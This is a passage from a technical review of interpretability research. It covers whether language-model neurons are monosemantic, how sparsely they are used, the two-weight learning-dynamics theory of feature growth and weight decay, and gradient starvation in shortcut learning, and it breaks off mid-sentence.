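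Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. Improving the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of units, the small versions should have had many neurons that mixed such features.

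The essay also revisits the circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that gain related uses during training.

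The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges, because including weaker activations brings in loosely related uses. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general, which could count as one use or several.

The essay drew both praise and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly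 changed the overall outlook.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because researchers can label every neuron in a network without understanding how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata also told the magazine that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's objection was a fair criticism of an informal essay with a preliminary audit, but Goodfire published more detailed evidence three weeks later.

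### Few neurons per token, or many?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

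The set of strongest neurons changes from token to token, so the researchers don't claim that the model could do without the other 92.2%. A neuron that is inactive when the model processes a recipe may be essential when it processes a legal contract. Low use per token is therefore compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found across prompts.

Tigges and colleagues also studied what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than sorting neurons by the texts that activate them, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were polysemantic. Given only a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating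 the neuron's strong activations from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

A pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons, but these were a smaller share of their total.

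| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of the largest model by listing its active neurons therefore requires a much longer list.

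The budget may account for part of the increase. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% budget allows them a smaller absolute rise. For example, the loss can rise by 0.087 from 3 but only by 0.058 from 2. Nobody has measured how much of the increase this stricter limit explains.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 7.8%. The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons as kept raises the share to about 18%. If all active neurons compete for places in one ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the budget. That is still a small share, but half as large again as the original figure.

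The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert received only legal text, for example, its neurons could respond only to legal text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Nobody has yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

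All these averages also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful where a model behaves unexpectedly. It suggests repeating the tests on nonsense text, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large rise on rare inputs like these.

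### What neurons add to the output

Most descriptions of neurons start from what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", because the program is called John the Ripper, although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

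In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that neurons rarely mix unrelated features within a single prediction. It doesn't rule out superposition, which could mean that a neuron serves unrelated features on different inputs.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A network can thus rely on many neurons for one answer even if each is easy to describe.

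### Small groups of neurons that recur

Li and Subramani chose their tasks in advance, and a human category such as "addition" may not match how a model divides its computation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the neurons instead. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to pick the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

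They then tested the communities on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after an ablation. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A community passed on a given prompt if it met three conditions in some set of layers $S$:

- Zeroing the community's neurons in $S$ gave a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community was necessary.
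- Zeroing the other MLP neurons in $S$ gave a divergence of at most 0.2, so the community was sufficient there.
- Zeroing the community and those other neurons together gave a divergence of at least 0.7, so the layers mattered in the first place.

Without the last condition, any group of neurons in a layer that has no effect on the prediction would count as sufficient. When the researchers removed other neurons, they always kept a few that are influential on a large share of all prompts. They also left attention and the MLPs in other layers running, so "sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a complete circuit.

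One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Zeroing these neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the always-influential ones, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

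No single neuron in this community of six was necessary. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still zeroed.

| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but the three in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
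| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 could produce most of its community's effect alone, yet removing it from the full community hardly changed the prediction. Other communities were less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They passed in at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Many communities handled set phrases, such as "each other", or lowered the score of one particular word. Grammatical communities were 2.9% of those classified but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts covered.

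The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on larger groups, or the method may have missed the small ones, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%. The algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community, although a neuron could belong to several. It also analyses only the last token, so it can't find groups that pass information between positions, and it detects frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones.

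### Measuring spread with entropy

Bayesian ablation, a method from 2025, measures how spread out reliance is by means of entropy. A simplified calculation shows the idea. If unit $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total reliance, and the shares sum to 1, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If four units have equal shares, $H$ is 2 bits and the effective number of units, $2^H$, is 4. If one unit has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, $H$ is about 0.24 bits and the effective number is about 1.2. Entropy takes all the shares into account, unlike a count of the units above some cutoff.

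But the entropy has the same limits as the scores used to compute the shares. Shapley values don't distinguish two components that can replace each other from two that are both needed, so the entropy is 1 bit for either pair. Ablations like the ones on the "an" community can show which kind of pair it is.

### Do these results conflict?

The findings on labels, sparsity, reuse and redundancy could all be true of one network, because most of them measure different things. For example, a network with 1,000 neurons might answer questions about 100 cities, using ten separate neurons for each city. Every neuron would have one job. Each question would use 1% of the neurons, and no neuron would be used on even half of the questions. If any five of a city's neurons were enough to answer a question about it, removing one would not change the answers. A larger network with 20 neurons for each of 500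 cities would use a smaller share of its neurons per question, 0.2%, but twice as many of them.

inneratom-ai and Goodfire disagree more about what should count as "clean" than about the measurements. Having a clear job for each neuron matters most if the goal is to describe neurons one at a time, but the number of neurons involved matters more if the goal is to explain a whole prediction. That number rises with model size in every dense family tested.

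Evidence on neurons can't settle the disagreement about superposition for the whole network. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, each of which adds its own direction to a residual stream with only 2,304 dimensions. At most 2,304 of those directions could be perpendicular to one another, so even if every neuron had only one function, their outputs would have to overlap in the stream, as the three features do in two units. Ablating one neuron could then cleanly test what that neuron does, even if removing a direction from the stream also disrupted the directions that overlap with it.

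The results of Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap count against the view that neurons in the MLPs are mostly arbitrary mixtures. The 90% figure is the least certain part, because it depends on how the auditors decide whether a neuron has one job or two. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure.

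## How does training strengthen a feature that already helps?

A network comes to rely on a feature through many small weight updates. If the network has more than one layer, strengthening a useful feature makes the next update to it larger. This happens even in a network with only two weights.

### Two weights in a row

Suppose an input feature $x$ reaches a hidden unit through a weight $a$, and the unit passes it to the output through a weight $b$. The network is linear, so the output is $abx$. The target is $sx$, where $s$ is a fixed number. The product $u = ab$ is the feature's strength. It also measures how much the network relies on the feature, since replacing $x$ with its average, which is zero, changes the output by $ux$.

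Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks learn. If $x$ has a variance of 1 and the steps are small, gradient descent follows

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

The constant $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate, so it sets the time scale. The factor $s - ab$ is the remaining error. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to that error times the other weight, because $a$ affects the output only through $b$, and $b$ receives no signal from the feature when $a$ is zero.

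If $s = 1$ and both weights are 0.1, each weight changes at a rate of $0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.099$. When both are 0.5, the rate is $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. When both reach 0.9, the error has shrunk to 0.19, and the rate falls to $0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.171$. If both weights are exactly zero, neither ever changes.

The product rule turns the two equations into one for the strength, $\tau\, du/dt = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$. When $a = b$, both squares equal $u$, and

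$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

Assuming $a = b$ is reasonable when the weights start small, because $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during training. Two weights that start near zero are therefore almost equal by the time they are large.

For networks with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues transform the inputs so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A feature is then an input pattern paired with an output pattern, and $s$ measures how strongly the two are associated in the training data. $s$ can be larger than 1 because it is not a correlation coefficient.

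### A strong feature and a weak one

Solving the equation from a starting strength $u_0$ gives an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

The table follows two features that both start at 0.001. For comparison, it includes a one-layer network, in which each feature has a single weight $w$ that obeys $\tau\, dw/dt = s - w$.

| Time | Two layers, $s = 3$ | Two layers, $s = 1$ | One layer, $s = 3$ | One layer, $s = 1$ |
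|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $\tau$ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| $2\tau$ | 2.95 | 0.052 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| $3\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| $4\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
| $5\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 0.99 |

In the two-layer network, the feature with $s = 3$ reaches half its final strength at $1.33\tau$, when the weaker feature has reached only about 0.014. The weaker feature gets halfway at $3.45\tau$. In the one-layer network, both get halfway at $0.69\tau$, because the stronger feature grows three times as fast but has three times as far to go. Both networks can represent exactly the same functions, so the reinforcement comes from how depth changes learning.

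At $2\tau$ in training, the two-layer network relies almost entirely on the stronger feature, but that feature has not slowed the learning of the weaker one. Each feature's equation contains only its own $u$ and $s$, so the network would learn the weaker feature at the same time even if the stronger one were deleted from the data. Features that predict the same answer do affect each other's learning, because each reduces the error that the other could have corrected.

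Smaller starting weights delay both features and widen the gap between them. From a starting strength of 0.1, the two features reach half their final strength at $0.56\tau$ and $1.10\tau$. From one millionth, they reach it at $2.49\tau$ and $6.91\tau$. Starting stronger than another feature also gives a temporary advantage. If two features both have $s = 1$ but one starts at 0.002 and the other at 0.001, the first gets halfway about $0.35\tau$ sooner, but both end at 1.

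Even unrelated features can compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues show that when a network has fewer hidden units than features, the only stable outcome is to keep the strongest features. With two hidden units and features of strengths 3, 2 and 1, the network keeps only the first two. Features can also interfere early in training if their random starting weights overlap in the hidden layer. The exact solution assumes no such overlap, but it was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights, both for linear networks and for a network with a nonlinear activation function. Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

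### Why frequent use speeds up growth

"Repeated use" during training can mean that one feature helps with several outputs. Suppose the hidden unit has two outgoing weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and both outputs need the feature with $s = 1$. The incoming weight then receives the sum of two gradients:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b_1 (1 - ab_1) + b_2 (1 - ab_2)$$

The two uses act like a single use with $s = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. From the same starting strength of 0.001, the feature reaches half its final strength at $2.56\tau$ instead of $3.45\tau$. Each use therefore speeds up the other, as long as they share the incoming weight.

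It can also mean that the feature appears in more of the examples. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a model in which each skill $k$ has its own pair of weights and appears in a share $p_k$ of the data. Its strength obeys

$$\tau \frac{du_k}{dt} = 2\,p_k\, u_k\,(s - u_k)$$

A skill that appears a tenth as often therefore takes ten times as long to learn, though it ends up equally strong.

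Nam and colleagues compared this model with a two-layer nonlinear network trained on five skills. For each skill, the network had to find three particular bits in a string of 32 and report whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The most common skill appeared about 13 times as often as the rarest. The network learned more slowly than the model because it first had to discover which bits mattered, whereas the model has the right features built in. They estimated this delay from a network trained on one skill, which learned about 22 times as slowly as the model. After slowing the model by the same factor, they could predict when each of the five skills would emerge. They report a similar result for a transformer.

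This is good evidence that the equation describes more than linear networks, but the task suits it unusually well. Features of natural text constantly overlap, whereas in this task only one skill applies to each input, so the skills cannot affect one another's errors.

### Weight decay and unused features

Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which researchers call weight decay. Saxe and colleagues' equations don't include it, but adding it takes one line. If decay contributes $-\lambda a$ and $-\lambda b$ to the two weight equations, the strength obeys

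$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - \lambda - u)$$

A feature with $s$ above $\lambda$ now settles at a strength of $s - \lambda$, where the remaining error is $\lambda$ and the gradient from that error balances the decay. The feature keeps its strength only because it is still reducing the loss. A feature with $s$ below $\lambda$ never grows.

A one-layer network has no such threshold. Its weight settles at $s/(1 + \lambda)$, so decay weakens every feature but eliminates none. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the final strengths are:

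| $s$ | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |

Decay puts rare features at a disadvantage because it acts at every step, whether or not the feature appears. Combining decay with Nam and colleagues' equation gives a final strength of $s - \lambda/p$, or zero if that is negative, where $s$ is the final strength without decay, $\lambda$ is the decay rate and $p$ is the fraction of examples containing the feature. With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a feature present in every example ends at 0.95, one present in a tenth of them ends at 0.5, and one present in 4% never grows.

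If a feature stops helping because it no longer appears in the data, the loss provides no gradient for its weights. Only weight decay acts on them, and the feature's strength halves every $0.35\tau/\lambda$. Without decay, its strength would not change.

If instead the feature still appears but the target no longer depends on it, $s$ becomes zero and the feature adds errors. Gradient descent then weakens the feature even without weight decay, but ever more slowly, because small weights receive small gradients. From a strength of 1, the feature takes $4.5\tau$ to fall to 0.1 and another $45\tau$ to fall to 0.01. Weight decay removes what remains much faster, because it shrinks a weight by the same proportion whatever its size.

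### Dormant and active neurons

In a nonlinear network, a neuron can change what it responds to, so features don't have their own pairs of weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn features when all the weights start very small. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to affect the output noticeably.

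Let $r(x)$ be the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce. The utility of a dormant neuron $i$ is the average product of its own output, $f_i$, with that remainder:

$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x \big[ f_i(x) \cdot r(x) \big]$$

Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns toward whatever pattern gives it the highest utility, and its weights slowly grow. The neurons do this independently, because none of them is large enough to change the remainder. The first neuron whose accumulated utility reaches a threshold becomes active. The threshold is higher for neurons that started smaller.
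2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remainder, and so a new utility for every dormant neuron.

The loss should therefore stay flat during the first step and drop sharply during the second.

The two-weight features fit this description. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the feature with $s = 3$ accumulates utility three times as fast as the feature with $s = 1$, and both need to reach a total of 3.1. So they become active at about $1.04\tau$ and $3.11\tau$ respectively, slightly before they reach the halfway point in the exact solution. The turning step is the main addition, because it explains how a neuron finds a feature as well as how the feature grows.

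Kunin and colleagues checked the theory in four settings:

- For "diagonal" linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, they proved that the alternating process matches gradient descent with tiny steps as the starting weights approach zero.
- For ordinary linear networks, it predicted the order and timing of the features well, but the general statement remains a conjecture.
- For a simplified transformer made only of linear attention heads, it recovered an earlier analysis in which the heads pick up the main directions of variation in the data, largest first.
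- For a nonlinear network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock face, it predicted which frequencies the network would learn first.

The last experiment used the numbers 0 to 19, each encoded as a shifted copy of one pattern. The pattern was the sum of three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Each wave appears in both inputs and in the target, so its utility grows with the cube of its coefficient. Halving the coefficient therefore makes the theory's minimum waiting time, counted from the start of training, eight times as long.

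### Large weights, deeper networks and noise

All of this assumes small starting weights. Large starting weights barely change during training, and learning becomes approximately linear, as in the one-layer network. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The theory of alternating steps also covers only two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues concede that real loss curves often show no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small drops. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test on a large model, since a smooth loss curve would no longer be evidence against it.

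Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, extend part of this account to deeper networks. They prove that at a plateau where some neurons have incoming and outgoing weights close to zero, these weights stay small for a long time while their direction converges. In their experiments, a new subset of neurons then became active and the network moved to another plateau of the same kind. Nobody has proved that deep networks go through such a sequence throughout training.

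Practical training also adds noise, because each update uses a random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent). Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this noise mostly changes when features grow, rather than their order. A six-layer linear network trained on random batches still learned five features from strongest to weakest, but each took longer than without noise.

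They also found that the noise affecting a feature peaks before the network has fully learned it. In the two-weight network, this happens because the gradient for $a$ on a single example is proportional to $b(s - ab)x^2$, so it varies little between examples when $b$ is small or the error is gone, and most in between. Noise in a particular direction might therefore reveal a feature growing there before it reaches full strength. If the targets contain random errors, the noise never disappears, and the feature's strength keeps fluctuating around its final value.

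The derivation assumes that the layers start out balanced and aligned with the features, though the experiments gave similar results without those conditions. It also applies only to fully connected linear networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in diagonal linear networks, noise favours solutions that use fewer features.

### Neurons that gain related uses

Some neurons come to detect more things during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and proposes that a neuron's new functions develop from those it already has.

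The strength equation suggests why an established neuron would pick up a related input faster than a dormant one. Suppose the phrase "do it yourself" should produce much the same output as "diy". A neuron that already responds to "diy" might have an outgoing weight of 1, while a dormant neuron with a strength of 0.001 has an outgoing weight of about 0.03. The gradient for a new incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so the established neuron's weight for the new phrase grows about 30 times as fast. If the phrase required a different output, the large outgoing weight would produce errors, and the gradient would push the neuron away from responding to the phrase. On this account, a neuron's later uses should contribute to the output in much the same way as its earlier ones. The same should hold in later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, because they start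 with neurons that already have large weights.

Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and reports seeing the pattern in every network examined so far. In a retrained copy of InceptionV1, the least understandable neurons had also spread into neighbouring categories. But someone who already knows what a neuron ends up doing can easily find a story that links its stages. A stronger test would be to predict from an early checkpoint which new uses a neuron will gain, then compare the predictions with those for randomly chosen neurons.

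Evidence from fully trained models supports the argument from outgoing weights only indirectly. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that contributes to the output "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel. The inputs have little in common except the output they require, as the argument predicts, but nobody has reported which use developed first or whether one helped the other develop.

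### Circuits as competing units

The strength equation with weight decay has the same form as the logistic equation, which ecologists use to model a population growing toward the limit its environment can support. Strength takes the place of population size, and $s - \lambda$ sets both the growth rate and the limit. One could go further than the equation and treat circuits as units of selection. On this view, a network with random weights contains many weak circuits, those that lower the loss grow, and the rest die out.

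In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the clock-face addition task. A network can represent the numbers as points around a circle and add them by rotating. With 20 numbers, it could place consecutive numbers 18 degrees apart, 54 degrees apart, or at other spacings, each corresponding to a different frequency. Ding and colleagues treat these circles as species that are all present at the start and compete for limited resources.

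Features do not always compete, even on this task. In Kunin and colleagues' version, groups of neurons tuned to different frequencies fit their own waves without affecting one another. Six neurons are enough for a group to fit its wave as well as possible, and the network had 18 neurons for three waves. In a smaller network, the waves might have had to compete for neurons. Features that are only growing more slowly may also seem to have lost a competition if someone examines the network too early.

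A more basic objection is that nobody has given a general definition of the competing units. In the essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius recalls thinking of circuits as units of selection and seeing their definition as a detail to settle later, but now argues that the definition is the main problem. The predictions of "circuit Darwinism" change greatly with what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious choices don't seem consistent with one another.

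Kunin and colleagues' own results support this objection. Their theory starts from neurons, but the neuron was the wrong unit in an ordinary linear network, because one can mix the hidden neurons together and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the network's output. They had to redefine the units as directions in the hidden layer. In the simplified transformer, the units were attention heads, and in the addition task they were groups of neurons that shared a frequency. Each choice worked because they understood the mathematics of the task. For a language model, researchers would have to find the units by experiment, and the circuits that Li and Subramani found depended heavily on the attribution method.

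CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests working backward by finding components that training selects together and calling them a circuit. This gives the right answer for the two-weight network, since $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together. But in the network with two outputs, $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ all grow together while both outputs need the feature, so they look like one unit. If the second output then stops depending on the feature, $b_2$ shrinks while $b_1$ keeps $a$ from shrinking. The method would therefore identify one circuit early in training and a different one later.

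## When several features predict the answer, which one does the network use?

In many training sets, more than one feature predicts the answer. Photographs of cows, for example, often show grass too. A network could learn to recognize these photographs by the cow, the grass, or both. The features it uses depend partly on which one it learns first.

### How one feature can starve another

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, or on cross-entropy, which extends it to more than two classes. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the network's output is $f(x)$, the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The loss and its slope are

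$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For a linear network that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, x_i$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. It is the same for every feature, so each weight's gradient is the prediction error times the feature, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes. At $m = 0$ the factor is 0.5. Once one feature has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is 0.0067, and a second feature learns about 75 times more slowly than it would at $m = 0$, an effect called gradient starvation.

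Suppose every example has $x_1 = 3y$ and $x_2 = y$. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the first is three times as large. If their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at zero, $w_1$ is always three times $w_2$, so the first feature supplies nine-tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, $w_2$ is only 0.5. It would have reached 2.6 in the same time if the first feature had been missing from training. On an input with only the second feature, the network gives the right answer a probability of 62%, compared with 93% if it had trained without the first feature. In a network with more layers, the self-reinforcing growth of useful features can widen the gap.

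Starvation is weaker if the strong feature sometimes fails, because each example has its own factor. Suppose the strong feature gives a margin of 5 on 95% of examples and −5 on the rest. The factor is 0.0067 for the 95% and 0.9933 for the exceptions, so the exceptions supply 89% of the gradient for a second feature that is always right. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves more generally that a group of examples loses its influence on training once the network classifies them all correctly with high confidence. However, the network may memorise the exceptions instead of learning the second feature.

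### Brighter dogs and darker cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered two features that occur in only one of two classes. The first appears in every example of that class and the second in a fraction $\lambda$ of them. Under strong assumptions, including that different neurons respond to the two classes from the start, they proved that the second feature adds at most $\lambda$ times as much to the margin as the first.

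If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the network is 99.99% confident on the first feature alone, that feature gives a margin of 9.2. The second gives a margin of at most 0.92, or 72% confidence, even though it never occurs in the other class. Rarity alone would produce this limit, since the second feature gets a tenth as many updates. Starvation adds to this disadvantage because every example with the second feature also contains the first.

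They also trained a standard deep network to tell cats from dogs after making the dog pictures brighter and the cat pictures darker. It correctly classified every training image and every test image altered in the same way. On unaltered test images, its accuracy was 43.2%, which is worse than guessing if the two animals were equally common.

The network clearly relied on brightness. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that it used nothing else, but it could have learned something about whiskers or ears that brightness outweighed. A network may also represent a feature without using it, and retraining only the readout can sometimes bring that feature into use. The experiment also doesn't distinguish starvation from slow learning, because a network might have needed longer to learn the shapes of animals even without the brightness cue.

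### Spectral decoupling as a test

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in networks trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay when two features of unequal strength occur in some of the same examples. The proof covers networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change during training.

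Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary between the classes was curved. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

If starvation occurs because the margin grows too large, limiting the margin should help. Spectral decoupling does this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the network's output:

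$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The loss on an example is lowest where $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is a margin of about 1.6, and a larger margin raises the loss. If a strong feature varies between examples, it will push the margin too high on some and leave it too low on others, and the network can lower its loss by using other features to correct the difference. In the example with $3y$ and $y$, the penalty would stop the margin at about 1.6, but the first feature would still supply nine-tenths of it, because neither feature corrects an error that the other leaves.

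Pezeshki and colleagues compared ordinary training with spectral decoupling on several image tasks. In Colored MNIST, the network has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit's colour usually matches its label in training but usually contradicts it in the test. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair, and only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the harder test uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network.

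| Task | Usual accuracy, ordinary training | Usual accuracy, decoupling | Harder test, ordinary training | Harder test, decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (usual = training data) | 91.1% | 70.0% | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA (harder = worst group) | 94.6% | 91.6% | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% |

On Colored MNIST, a network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. Given coloured images with no digit, both this network and an ordinary one answered by colour and were right only 9.4% of the time, but only the ordinary network was completely confident in these answers. When the image also contained a digit, its shape could outweigh the colour in the network trained with spectral decoupling.

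The results fit the starvation account, but Colored MNIST is a weaker test than it seems. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicts about 85% of the training labels. A network that merely stopped neglecting shape would use both features and get at least 85% right in training. The network trained with decoupling got 70%, so the penalty made it favour the less predictive feature. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose the penalty's strength, as they did for all the methods they compared on that task, and they describe the results only as a probe. For CelebA, they used a variant with four settings, tuned separately for each class.

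### Predictivity and availability

Starvation explains why an early lead matters, but not which feature gets it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect which feature a network uses. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

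Predictivity is simple to calculate, but availability has no single definition. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by making a feature larger in the input or by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) instead uses tasks in which each feature is the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones), and treats the parity of a longer string as less available.

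Hermann and colleagues generated inputs of 100 numbers each from two hidden features, so that they could vary how well a feature predicts the label separately from how large it is in the input. The "core" feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature predicted it no more often but was up to 64 times as large in the input. The two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

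Some use of the shortcut can be justified statistically, because two imperfect clues may be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They fed both a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how closely the decisions followed each feature:

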